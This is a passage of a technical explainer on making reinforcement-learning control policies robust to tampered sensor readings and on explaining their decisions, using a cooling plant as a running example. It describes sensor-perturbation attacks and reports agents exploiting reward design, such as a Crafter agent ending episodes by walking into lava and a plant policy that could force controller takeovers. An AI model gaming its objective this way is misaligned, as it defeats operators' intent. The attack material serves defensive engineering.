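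Training the encoder on perturbed images reduced these rates to 15%, 13% and 7%. All the attacks assumed full access to the model's weights, so the rates for an attacker without that access could be much lower. Dino WM, a planning model that receives exact state readings as well as images, was also harder to steer towards a chosen plan. Perturbations designed only to cause failure still worked well against it. This is a reason to compare the plant's readings with a source outside the learned model, such as an energy balance calculated from water flow and temperature.

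### A test protocol for the plant

The engineer should set the budgets from the sensors' physical errors. On a thermometer whose scaled range covers 40 °C, the 0.05 in the linear example amounts to 2 °C. If the thermometer is accurate to 0.2 °C, its budget should be 0.005. If all 20 sensors have the same relative accuracy, the worst case moves the score by 0.1, so no combination of ordinary sensor errors can exceed the margin of 0.5.

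Each sensor that an outsider can reach needs a separate budget for tampering. If a heater could raise the outdoor thermometer's reading by 10 °C, or 0.25 on the scaled range, this error and the worst errors on the other 19 sensors would together move the score by up to 0.345, which is still within the margin. Someone who can rewrite readings on the network has no such physical limit, and only access controls can protect against that. The engineer should also increase the budgets until the policy fails. In this example, the decision reverses once every sensor is wrong by more than 0.025, five times its rated error.

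The tests should then run in order of strength, starting with faults and random noise. If a strong attack does less harm than random noise, the test is usually broken. For example, a deep Q-network picks a single best action, so the gradient of that choice is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues had to convert the Q-values to probabilities before their method could find a direction in which to change the input.

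The attack must also cover the whole system, including any filter that cleans the readings. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Dreamer agents, image compression and smoothing recovered part of the lost performance, but much of the benefit disappeared when the attacker accounted for the filter.

For each test, the report to the operator should give the mean return, the worst return and the number of broken limits. When there are several attacks, the engineer should find the most harmful one for each condition before averaging. Suppose the usual discounted cost is $400. One attack raises it to $500 on hot days and does nothing on mild days, while another does the opposite. If hot and mild days are equally common, each attack averages $450, but a real attacker would choose between them according to the weather and raise the cost to $500 every time.

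Without a validated simulator, the plant's engineer cannot safely run the strongest tests. The engineer can still run gradient attacks on the 315,360 logged states, since these attacks need only the policy and its inputs. They show what share of decisions an error within the budget can change, and in which states. The engineer can then check whether any of the changed settings would break a temperature limit. These tests cannot measure the harm from a sequence of altered readings, because the logs do not show how the plant would have responded.

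## Making a policy robust and proving bounds on its losses

If gradient attacks on the logged states show that ordinary sensor errors can change many of the plant's decisions, the engineer can retrain the policy to be less sensitive or filter the readings before they reach it. A certificate may then prove a bound on the harm that errors within a stated limit can still cause.

Attacking a policy while it learns is the obvious way to retrain it, but can prevent it from learning the task. Zhang and colleagues, who defined the state-adversarial decision process, tried this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An ordinary PPO policy scored 3,168 on accurate readings and 734 under the strongest of five attacks. When they attacked the policy during training, the robot never learned to hop, and the policy scored only 174 on accurate readings with half of the training steps attacked and 6 with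 every step attacked.

### Penalising changes in the policy's actions

Zhang and colleagues instead trained on accurate readings and added a penalty to the loss. For each state the agent visits, the algorithm searches the allowed readings B(s) for the one that changes the policy's action distribution most. With continuous actions, a PPO policy outputs a mean action μ(s) and draws the actual action from a normal distribution around it. If C is the covariance of that distribution, the penalty is

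½ Σ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

where the sum runs over the visited states. Suppose a policy at the plant sets the chilled water to 7.0 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If an allowed error can move the average to 8.0 °C, that state adds ½ × (1.0/0.5)² = 2 to the penalty. If the largest possible shift is 0.1 °C, it adds 0.02. The engineer multiplies the penalty by a weight κ, which sets how much ordinary performance the training may give up for steadier actions.

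A gradient search for the worst reading cannot start from the true reading, because the squared difference is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. One solution is to add random noise to the search. Another is convex relaxation, which takes a range of inputs and calculates a range that must contain every possible output of the network. Training then reduces an upper limit on the worst change.

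For a deep Q-network, the penalty compares action values. Let a\* be the preferred action on the true reading and c a small positive margin. Each state adds

max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) ], −c }

If an allowed error can make the plant's second-best setting look $0.50 better than its best one, the state adds 0.5 to the penalty. The state's contribution stops falling once the best setting looks better than the others by at least c on every allowed reading.

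The penalty raised Hopper's return under attack from 734 to 1,403, and its return on accurate readings also rose, to 3,523. On Humanoid, the return under attack rose from 884 to 6,074, and the return on accurate readings rose from 5,271 to 6,624. But robustness sometimes reduces performance when there is no attack. On the Atari game Freeway, the most robust deep Q-network scored 30.0, compared with 34.0 for an ordinary one.

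The theory supports the penalty less strongly than these results do. The penalty for each state is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The total variation distance D is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a KL divergence of 0.02 guarantees only that D is at most 0.1. The loss bound from the previous section is informative for the plant only if D is about 0.005 or less, so the evidence for the penalty comes from the attack tests.

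The penalty is also the same whether a changed action wastes a dollar or damages a chiller. But it is practical because, like the gradient attacks on the logged states, it needs no simulator.

### Training for the worst long-term result

An engineer can account for consequences by training the policy against a learned adversary like the one used for testing. The adversary first trains against a fixed policy, then the policy trains on the experience that the adversary's false readings produce, and the two continue to alternate. In SA-ATLA, the adversary chooses the false readings directly. In PA-ATLA, it chooses only a harmful action, and a gradient calculation produces the false readings. Both methods need a simulator.

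WocaR-RL, which Liang and colleagues published in 2022, estimates the worst case without training an adversary. It adds a second critic that learns from the target

r + γ min Q(s′, a′)

where the minimum covers only the actions that an allowed error could make the policy take in the new state. Suppose the plant's best next setting has a value of −390, but a small sensor error could make the policy choose one worth −440. With an electricity cost of $4, the ordinary target is −390.1 and the worst-case target is −4 + 0.99 × (−440) = −439.6. The policy then learns to avoid states where a small error would be expensive.

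Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, propose a cheaper estimate called Advis. It reuses runs that the agent has already recorded and gives more weight to those that an attack would make more likely. The weight of a run is

ρ = Π π_worst(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π_old is the probability of the action when the agent took it. π_worst is the least favourable probability that an allowed error could give that action, which is the lowest if the action turned out well and the highest if it turned out badly. The earlier method Radial uses the same probabilities but handles each step separately. Advis multiplies them across the steps of a run, so it can account for errors that build up.

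Andam and colleagues trained all these methods with PPO for 2 million steps and tested each against 2,328 learned attackers. The table gives the return on accurate readings, followed by the lowest return under attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action penalty | 4,903; 3,796 | 3,555; 1,129 | 6,129; 401 |
| Radial | 4,054; 4,028 | 3,487; 859 | 3,114; 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401; 343 | 3,261; 869 | 6,132; 222 |
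| PA-ATLA | 4,294; 1,934 | 3,106; 615 | 5,781; 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666; −89 | 3,317; 596 | 6,403; 185 |
| Advis | 4,781; 4,111 | 2,600; 1,569 | 4,627; 2,155 |

Advis had the best worst-case result on all three tasks, but its clean return on Hopper was the lowest, 27% below that of the action penalty. An operator who expects only ordinary sensor errors might reasonably prefer the penalty. On Walker2d, the penalty also did better than Advis on average when the comparison included more than the strongest 2% of attackers.

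There are several reasons to be cautious about this comparison. Andam and colleagues implemented all the methods themselves, including rival ones, and tested each method alone, whereas earlier work often combined other methods with the action penalty. They chose each method's final settings using the same attackers that produced the scores. They also did not include an undefended policy, so the table does not show how much protection each method added.

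The number of attackers matters a great deal. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues reported a return of 2,468 under attack for the action penalty on Walker2d. In the 2026 tests, which used the same budget but a newer simulator and separately trained policies, the return was 401. Andam and colleagues also trained 432 versions of one attacker against each of six defences, and the most effective versions mostly differed from one defence to another. An engineer therefore has to tune the attack again for each policy, because an attacker that defeated the old policy may fail against a new one that is still vulnerable to other attackers.

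### How strong the training adversary should be

A policy improves by comparing actions, so it learns nothing if the adversary makes every action equally bad. If the narrow bridge in the earlier example were the only way across the valley, the traveller would learn nothing about how to cross from an adversary that made every crossing fail. If there were also a wide bridge, the traveller would learn from the same attack to use that one.

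Allowing too large an error also spoils the estimate in Advis. Suppose the error lowers the probability of each recorded action from 0.5 to 0.4. The weight of the run is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, after 10 steps and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 100 steps, so the run contributes almost nothing. If the error lowers each probability only to 0.49, the weight after 100 steps is still 0.13. Andam and colleagues therefore start with a small error budget and raise it during training. The policy should be less sensitive by the time the budget is large, which keeps the weights usable. They also calculate the weights over short stretches of each run.

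That schedule applies the same budget in every state. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the strength to the situation. They allow an attack only if some policy could still achieve

Q\*(attacked) ≥ Q\*(worst) + α [ Q\*(clean) − Q\*(worst) ]

Each Q\* is the value of the best policy for those conditions, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that, from some state at the plant, the best policy costs $400 when readings are accurate, and the best policy for the strongest attack costs $1,200. With α = 0.3, the adversary may use only attacks under which a well-adapted policy could keep the cost to 1,200 − 0.3 × (1,200 − 400) = $960. In practice, a learned critic estimates the return that would remain at each attack strength.

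α also determines how cautious the policy becomes. Roughly, training favours a safer action when its gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times its loss in normal conditions. If a colder water setting costs $10 more when readings are accurate, the policy should choose it when it saves more than about $4.30 in the worst case at α = 0.3, or more than $40 at α = 0.8.

Schott and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which the agent must pass dangerous cells to reach a goal while the adversary alters its movements. Planning for the full worst case made the agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. With α = 0.3, it reached the goal while still allowing for some risk. They also report that intermediate values of α made neural-network policies more robust across a range of attack strengths than a fixed or randomly chosen strength did, without giving up normal performance.

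### Why there may be no best policy

Training against even a well-chosen adversary cannot always produce a policy that is best in every state, as the three-state example from the previous section shows. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next state, and state 3 leads back to state 1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 and for each step it stays in state 2 or 3. With γ = 0.99 and an attacker who can make any state look like any other, the values are as follows.

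| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for accurate readings, not attacked | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, attacked | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on, attacked | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Choose at random, attacked | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Always staying does best from states 2 and 3 but earns nothing from state 1. To do better from state 1, a policy would have to move on at least sometimes when it sees the reading for that state. The attacker could then show that reading in states 2 and 3 and make the agent leave them. Zhang and colleagues use this argument to prove that, against an optimal attacker, there may be no best policy among those that follow a fixed rule and look only at the current reading.

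Memory can help the agent avoid this problem in the example. Suppose the agent stays where it is and moves on only after a step that earned nothing. From state 1 it earns nothing on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a value of 99. From the other two states it earns the full 100. The rule uses only rewards, so false readings don't affect it, but a false reward would. At the plant, a policy could similarly check whether its last few settings had the expected effect on a separately protected electricity meter.

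### Filtering the readings

A filter can also use recent readings, for example by averaging the last few. Unlike the training methods, filtering leaves the policy unchanged, so it suits an owner who has bought a finished policy. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested such filters on policies trained with DQN (a deep Q-network), PPO and SAC. The two simulated tasks were LunarLander, in which the agent lands a small spacecraft using 8 readings, and Highway, in which it drives through traffic using 25.

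Mohan and colleagues tested six trained agents under four attack conditions (three attacks and no attack) and eight filter conditions (seven filters and no filter), which makes 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 configurations. They ran each configuration at five budgets from 0 to 0.05, with three random seeds and 40 episodes per seed, for a total of 115,200 episodes. They averaged the return over the budgets and divided it by the clean return, so a score of 1 means no loss. The table shows results for LunarLander.

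| Filter | DQN, one gradient step | DQN, repeated steps | SAC, one gradient step | SAC, repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.967 | 0.590 |
| Average of last 3 readings | 0.805 | 0.871 | 0.970 | 0.752 |
| Median of last 5 readings | 0.794 | 0.847 | 0.968 | 0.656 |
| Added random noise | 0.728 | 0.804 | 0.827 | 0.556 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 0.547 | 0.429 | 0.387 | 0.346 |
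| Clipping outliers | −0.453 | −0.467 | −0.862 | −0.846 |
| Replacing suspicious readings | −2.018 | −2.019 | −0.633 | −0.634 |

Averaging, or temporal smoothing, was the most reliable filter. It recovered about two-fifths of what SAC lost to the attack that used repeated gradient steps. Rounding, also called feature squeezing, did more harm than the attacks. On a thermometer with a 40 °C range, 16 levels are about 2.7 °C apart, so rounding could add an error of over 1.3 °C to a device that is accurate to 0.2 °C.

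The filters that check for abnormal readings lowered the scores the most. A negative score means the average return fell below zero, although the clean return was well above it. A lander's readings change quickly even when nothing is wrong, so these filters probably replaced or clipped many accurate readings.

No filter was safe on every task. On Highway, SAC kept its full return under attack without a filter. Averaging cut its return to about 0.54, clipping to about 0.31 and the detector to about 0.16. Averaging should do less harm at the plant, because the three readings it combines are five minutes old on average and a room's temperature changes little in that time.

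The PPO results are hard to use. On LunarLander, the PPO agent was so weak that some attacks appeared to improve it. On Highway, PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every filter in the results table, including the filters that badly disrupted SAC. The simplest explanation is that this policy takes much the same actions whatever it observes, so its constant score is not evidence of robustness.

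Mohan and colleagues trained only one agent for each algorithm and task, and their three seeds varied only the test episodes. The ranking of the filters could therefore change with another training run. Their results table also omits the configurations without an attack, so it does not show how much each filter alone reduces performance.

The attacks were also weak. Repeated gradient steps harmed DQN less than a single step did, which should be a warning sign. Mohan and colleagues divided the budget into ten equal steps, so the attack reached the edge of the budget only if every step went in the same direction. Larger steps, with the total change capped at the budget, would make a stronger attack.

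The attacks also did not adapt to the filters. They calculated each error from the policy without accounting for the filter, so errors in opposite directions could cancel when the filter averaged them. An attacker who knew about the filter could lower three successive readings by 0.05 each, and the average would also fall by 0.05. Although the benchmark is good evidence that a filter can ruin a working policy, it does little to show that averaging would stop a capable attacker.

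### Proving that an action will not change

A certificate can prove that the next attack on a single decision will fail, which testing against ever stronger attacks cannot do. The earlier linear example was effectively a certificate, because ordinary sensor errors could not move the score far enough to change the setting.

For a neural network, convex relaxation gives a range of possible outputs, but the range may be too wide to be useful. Suppose two units output the same reading, between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a simple method that treats the units as independent gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width can grow from layer to layer, so certificates work best on networks trained to keep the ranges narrow.

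Zhang and colleagues measured the share of decisions they could certify in four Atari games, allowing each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range. For networks trained with the convex-relaxation version of their penalty, the share was 100% on Pong and Freeway, 98.4% on BankHeist and 47.5% on RoadRunner. For networks trained with a version that uses gradient steps to search for bad inputs, the share was zero in all four games. One of these networks still played Pong perfectly under attack, so a missing certificate is not evidence that a policy is fragile.

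A controller can also use these ranges to choose its actions. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes CARRL, a 2020 method that calculates the lowest value each action could have, given the possible sensor errors, and picks the action whose lowest value is highest. If setting A has an estimated value of −395 that could be as low as −430, and setting B has an estimated value of −400 that could be only as low as −405, CARRL picks B. The guarantee applies to the network's estimates, so it is only as reliable as the Q-function.

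### Proving a bound on the total return

Total return is harder to certify, because one changed action leads to different states and further changes. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues considered a certified return impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks. Randomised smoothing avoids this difficulty by adding normally distributed noise to every reading before it reaches the policy. If the noise is much larger than an attacker's changes, the policy receives almost the same mixture of readings with or without the attack, so its average results can't differ much.

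With noise of standard deviation σ and an attack of total size ε, the total variation distance between the two mixtures is at most

D = 2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the total cost of a run always lies between 0 and b, then

expected cost under attack ≤ expected cost without attack + bD

Consider a run of 100 decisions at the plant, a little over eight hours. Each decision costs at most $20, so b is $2,000, and the usual total is $400. Let σ be 0.05 and ε be 0.02, on readings scaled from 0 to 1:

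D = 2Φ(0.2) − 1 = 0.159

extra cost ≤ 2,000 × 0.159 = $317

The engineer has to estimate the cost without an attack by running the policy with the added noise. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, adds a margin of about $33 at 99% confidence for 10,000 simulated runs. If those runs average $400, the certificate guarantees an expected cost of at most $750 under attack.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because ε limits the combined error on all the sensors over the whole run, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. An attacker who altered only one thermometer reading could change it by up to 0.8 °C. If the error were spread evenly over 20 sensors and 100 decisions, each reading could change by only 0.00045, or 0.018 °C for the thermometer, which is less than a tenth of its rated error.

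If every reading could be wrong by its rated 0.2 °C throughout the run, ε would be 0.224 and D would be 0.97. The bound on the cost would then be $2,349, which is above the $2,000 maximum and so guarantees nothing. Raising σ to 0.5 would lower the bound to about $754 before the sampling margin, if the policy still cost $400. But that would mean noise with a standard deviation of 20 °C on each thermometer, which is too much for any useful policy to work.

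An average can also hide rare disasters. Li and colleagues therefore certify a risk-sensitive score:

U = (1/β) log E [ exp(β × return) ]

A negative β gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose one policy at the plant always costs $400, while another costs $300 in nine runs out of ten and $1,300 in the tenth. Both average $400. With costs measured in hundreds of dollars and β = −0.2, the second policy scores the same as a guaranteed cost of $547. At β = −0.6, it scores the same as a guaranteed cost of $920.

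The method considers every distribution of runs within a set distance of the unattacked one and finds the lowest score among them. The experiments used LunarLander, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, and a model of a machine that wears out. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified scores, especially with large budgets. This held even when the certificate covered the ordinary average. On LunarLander, the certified score rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8, where the policy became too cautious.

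One possible reason comes from the machine model, where maintenance costs 2 if the operator acts early and 5 once the machine reaches its worst condition. A risk-averse policy repairs the machine sooner, so a small error in the wear reading is less likely to change its decision in a badly worn state. A policy that is too cautious makes unnecessary repairs.

The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation of a run. According to Li and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues showed in 2021 that using the whole budget at the first step is the worst case for the ordinary expected return. The new paper adopts that assumption for the risk-sensitive score without proving it separately. Without that proof, operators should not rely on the certificate at a plant where an attacker could tamper with readings all day.

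### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only tampering within its budget. A stuck sensor or a forged network message can exceed any budget based on rated accuracy. The certificate also doesn't cover a tenant who switches servers on and off, which affects the system without altering any reading. If the engineer estimated the unattacked cost in a simulator, the guarantee also depends on the simulator being accurate.

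A bound on cost does not keep the plant within its temperature limits either. The same distance D also bounds how much an attack can change the probability of any event during a run. If the noisy policy breaks a limit in 1% of unattacked runs, the certificate with D = 0.159 guarantees only that it does so in at most 16.9% of attacked runs. An operator would need a much lower bound for a fault that could damage a chiller.

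Finally, an action certificate proves that the policy will take the same action on every allowed reading, but not that the action is a good one. For example, a policy that always chose the warmest water setting would be fully certified, even though it would overheat the building every summer.

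## Producing explanations of a black-box policy

A certificate can prove that small errors will not change a policy's action, but it does not explain why the policy chose that action. People at the cooling plant need explanations for different purposes. An operator who sees the policy chilling a water tank at 2 a.m. has five minutes to decide whether to override it. An engineer tracing a fault wants to know whether a bad decision came from a sensor, the reward or a wrong value estimate. An auditor approving the release cares more about how the policy will behave in a heatwave than about any single decision.

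*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or the whole policy. These categories roughly match what the operator, the engineer and the auditor need, respectively.

### Why sequential decisions are hard to explain

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, point out that agents learn to maximise their total reward over time, so an explanation of the next action alone may leave out its purpose. For example, the policy chills the tank at 2 a.m. because of the heat expected at 2 p.m. That heat is not among the 20 readings, so nobody can check the reason against them the way anyone can check an image classifier's label against the photograph.

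A planner could show the operator the afternoon temperatures it predicted. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists more transparent predictions among the possible benefits of learning a model. A model-free agent has no explicit forecast to show. Its Q-value of −400 combines electricity and comfort penalties over many hours into one number.

Explanation methods recover different parts of the missing information.

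| Method | Question it answers | Possible answer at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which readings influenced this choice? | Mainly the electrical load |
| Reward decomposition | What did the policy trade for what? | More electricity for fewer overheated rooms |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the choice? | An outdoor temperature of 29 °C instead of 33 °C |
| Trajectory summary | How does the policy act when it matters most? | Recordings of the hottest afternoons |
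| Future-reward forecast | When will the costs and savings arrive? | Extra cost until 5 a.m., savings from 2 p.m. |
| Similar training episodes | What happened in situations like this? | A humid afternoon last July |

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its influence on the chosen action. One way to calculate it is to replace a reading with its usual value and run the network again. Suppose the policy estimates a value of −$400 for colder water and −$408 for warmer water, a gap of $8. If substituting the average electrical load reduces the gap to $1, but substituting the average indoor humidity reduces it only to $7.50, the load mattered far more. A quicker method uses the gradient, which shows how fast the gap changes as each reading moves slightly. When the input is an image, the scores form a heat map called a saliency map.

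These scores can mislead when readings are linked. If two thermometers always agree and the network uses both, replacing either one may change little, so both look unimportant. Replacing the load alone may also create a combination that never occurs, such as a low load in a full building.

Attribution can show the engineer that a policy relies on a faulty sensor. It helps the operator less, because knowing that the load mattered doesn't explain what the action was meant to achieve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) avoided attribution methods in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, partly because the results can depend on subjective interpretation.

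### Reward decomposition

A reward is often the sum of several quantities that people understand separately. Reward decomposition learns a Q-function for each one. Suppose the plant's owner adds a charge for chiller wear to the existing reward, which covers electricity and temperature limits. The policy's preference for colder water might then break down as follows, in discounted dollars.

| Setting | Energy | Temperature limits | Wear | Total |
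|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colder water | −372 | −8 | −20 | −400 |
| Warmer water | −355 | −41 | −12 | −408 |
| Colder minus warmer | −17 | +33 | −8 | +8 |

The policy's choice costs $17 more in electricity and $8 more in wear but avoids $33 in penalties for overheated rooms. An operator who knows that the building will be empty for a holiday that the policy has no data about can use this breakdown to see that the $33 advantage disappears and warmer water is the better choice.

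*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) calls the bottom row a reward difference explanation. For rewards with many parts, it also defines a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds the total of the chosen action's disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total $25, so the $33 advantage on temperature limits is enough on its own. The full row is short enough to show when the reward has only three parts, but the reward in OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 had more than ten.

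#### Learning the separate values

The separate values are useful only if they all describe the same policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore use one future action for every part:

a⁺ = the action a′ with the highest Σ Q_c(s′, a′)

target for part c = r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

where the sum runs over the parts of the reward. An earlier method, HRA, lets each part choose its own best future action. Suppose that, in the plant's next state, a cold setting has values of −380 for energy and −5 for temperature limits, while a warm setting has −350 and −60. The totals are −385 and −410, so the policy will choose the cold setting, and the correct values are −380 and −5. HRA would use −350 for energy and −5 for temperature limits, as if the plant could run both settings at once. Its total of −355 is $30 better than any real setting.

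This mistake affected behaviour in a small grid world, where an HRA agent standing directly below a treasure kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would end the episode, and the agent's separate values showed that its estimates for the other moves included both the treasure and some gold that it would never collect. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that their own update converges on the right value for every part, but only when the values are stored in a table.

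#### Finding faults with the separate values

On LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that two agents that landed well based their decisions almost entirely on shaping rewards, the small extra rewards that designers add to speed up learning. The penalty for crashing had little effect, even near the ground. They also found large positive values for parts of the reward that can only be negative. The training software had produced small positive errors early on, and bootstrapping had amplified them. Looking only at the total value would probably have hidden both faults.

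*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to actor-critic methods. It measures each part's influence by removing that part and calculating how much the best direction for changing the action shifts. A part can therefore have a large value but little influence. In the plant's table, energy makes up most of the cost, but the policy would still choose colder water if the energy part were removed. Removing the temperature limits would reverse the choice, with totals of −392 and −367.

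They also compared predicted values with the returns that followed. On LunarLander, the predicted values for landing were wrong just after touchdown. The simulator gave the landing reward many steps later, and the agent's readings stayed constant in the meantime, so the network could not predict how soon the reward would come. Adding a reading for the time since the lander stopped moving greatly improved the predictions. An engineer at the plant could make the same comparison for each part of the reward, and a persistent error in one part might point to a missing sensor.

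Changing the weights of the parts shows what the current policy would cost under new prices. As MacGlashan and colleagues warn, it doesn't show what a policy retrained for those prices would do. The values are also the network's estimates, so poisoned electricity meter readings would produce a neat but false explanation.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the policy's action. At the plant, an engineer can try every change to one or two readings without a simulator. With ten levels per sensor, there are 180 ways to change one reading and 15,390 ways to change two.

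Unlike an adversarial perturbation, a counterfactual should describe a situation that could really occur. "The policy would have chosen warmer water at 29 °C outdoors" is a useful explanation. If an imperceptible change in five unrelated readings has the same effect, the engineer has found a weakness in the policy rather than a useful explanation of its choice.

Counterfactual edits can also test what a value estimate depends on. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studied the critic of a PPO agent trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. The researchers added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe in states from the game and left everything else unchanged. The critic gave its highest value to the version with both in 95.6% of cases, compared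 with 25% expected from a random ranking. It also valued a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.3% of cases, compared with 50% for a random ranking.

The critic's values also helped explain why the agent ended 69% of 10,000 test episodes by walking into lava. The agent lost reward whenever its health fell, but dying in lava carried no penalty. Just before entering the lava, it was nearly always short of food, water or energy, and in 72% of cases the critic predicted a negative return from continuing. Some of the other deaths may have been accidents. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour stopped and the agent did much better on the two hardest tasks.

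The cooling plant could have the same fault. All of its rewards are negative, so ending an episode early always looks better than continuing, unless the engineer penalizes it. If training episodes end whenever the conventional controller takes over, the policy can save about $400 by forcing a takeover. The engineer should set the penalty for each takeover to at least the cost of running the conventional controller afterwards.

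These edits explain the critic, which a PPO agent doesn't use to choose actions once training ends. The engineer should therefore make the same edits to the policy's inputs and check that its actions change too.

### Summaries, forecasts and similar episodes

Nobody can watch a whole year of decisions, so a trajectory summary picks out a few important stretches. A common rule is to pick states where the best and worst actions have very different values. Twenty one-hour recordings from the plant would contain 240 decisions, or 0.2% of a year. They would show an auditor roughly how the policy behaves on difficult days but, like ordinary acceptance tests, could easily miss a backdoor. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines such recordings with the separate reward values, so viewers also see the trade-offs behind the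 actions.

A future-reward forecast splits the Q-value by time instead of by type:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + … + γᴺ⁻¹E[r_N₋₁] + the value of everything later

A network can learn these terms by bootstrapping, because the reward ten steps after this state is the reward nine steps after the next one. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) describes this approach and suggests that future work could also separate rewards by type.

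Suppose that chilling the tank at 2 a.m. costs an extra $1 per interval for three hours and saves $2 per interval for three hours from 2 p.m. With γ = 0.999, the Q-values show only that chilling is about $26 better. A forecast shows the extra cost followed by the saving, so the operator can see why the policy chills the tank. The forecast must be long enough to include the saving. Towers and colleagues used 40-step forecasts in a video game, but 40 steps at the plant cover only three hours and twenty minutes, so the operator would see only the cost.

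Links to similar training episodes give the operator a concrete example. Towers and colleagues tested a method that finds a similar situation in the agent's training data and shows a video of what the agent did next. In their survey, it was the only one of four methods that clearly helped users identify an agent's goal. At the plant, the nearest match in the logs would show the old controller's decisions instead of the policy's. The search would still be useful to an auditor, because it would find no matching record to support the policy's choice of any of the 231 unused settings.

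### VIPER and surrogate policies

The methods so far explain parts of a policy's behaviour. A surrogate policy is a complete, readable policy that imitates the network. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which produces a surrogate policy in the form of a decision tree. Each branch compares a reading with a threshold, and each leaf gives an action.

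VIPER works in rounds:

1. It runs the network and records each state with the action the network chose.
2. It fits a tree to these records.
3. It runs the tree and records which action the network would have chosen in every state the tree reaches.
4. It adds these records to the others, fits a new tree and repeats. At the end, it keeps the tree that performs best.

Running the tree supplies the examples of recovery that a demonstrator's own records often lack. An older method, DAgger, also does this but treats all mistakes as equally serious. VIPER samples each state in proportion to

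V(s) − min Q(s, a)

which is the most that a wrong action could cost there. If the plant's settings range from −400 to −402 on a mild night and from −400 to −480 on a hot afternoon, the weights are 2 and 80. The afternoon appears 40 times as often in the tree's training data. If the network has no Q-function, VIPER uses the logarithms of its action probabilities instead.

Bastani and colleagues show why counting mistakes is not enough to judge a policy. In their example, the best policy walks left along a row of states and turns off at one junction to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left makes only one mistake but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere but reaches another reward nearly as large.

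#### Size and performance

The table compares VIPER's trees with the networks they imitate. The size counts both branches and leaves.

| Task | Tree size | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart and pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three returns are the highest possible, and the HalfCheetah tree lost about 4%. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to match VIPER's score on Atari Pong. The Pong tree received seven measurements, such as the position and speed of the ball, so it did not have to interpret images. The plant's policy already works from 20 readings, so it suits this approach better than a policy that uses a camera.

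A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves. An operator can follow the path to one action, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly argues that people cannot work through VIPER's deep trees themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. Smaller trees may therefore perform just as well.

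#### What a tree makes checkable

Software can check a tree that is too large for a person to read. If the plant's policy must never choose the warmest water when it is over 30 °C outside, a program can go through every leaf that chooses the warmest water and check whether the path to it allows an outdoor temperature above 30 °C. The check is exact and needs no model of the plant.

It is also easy to calculate how far the readings must move before a tree changes its action. For the Pong tree, the calculation took less than 2.9 seconds per state. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and failed to finish the fifth within an hour. Reluplex has successors, so the gap may be smaller today.

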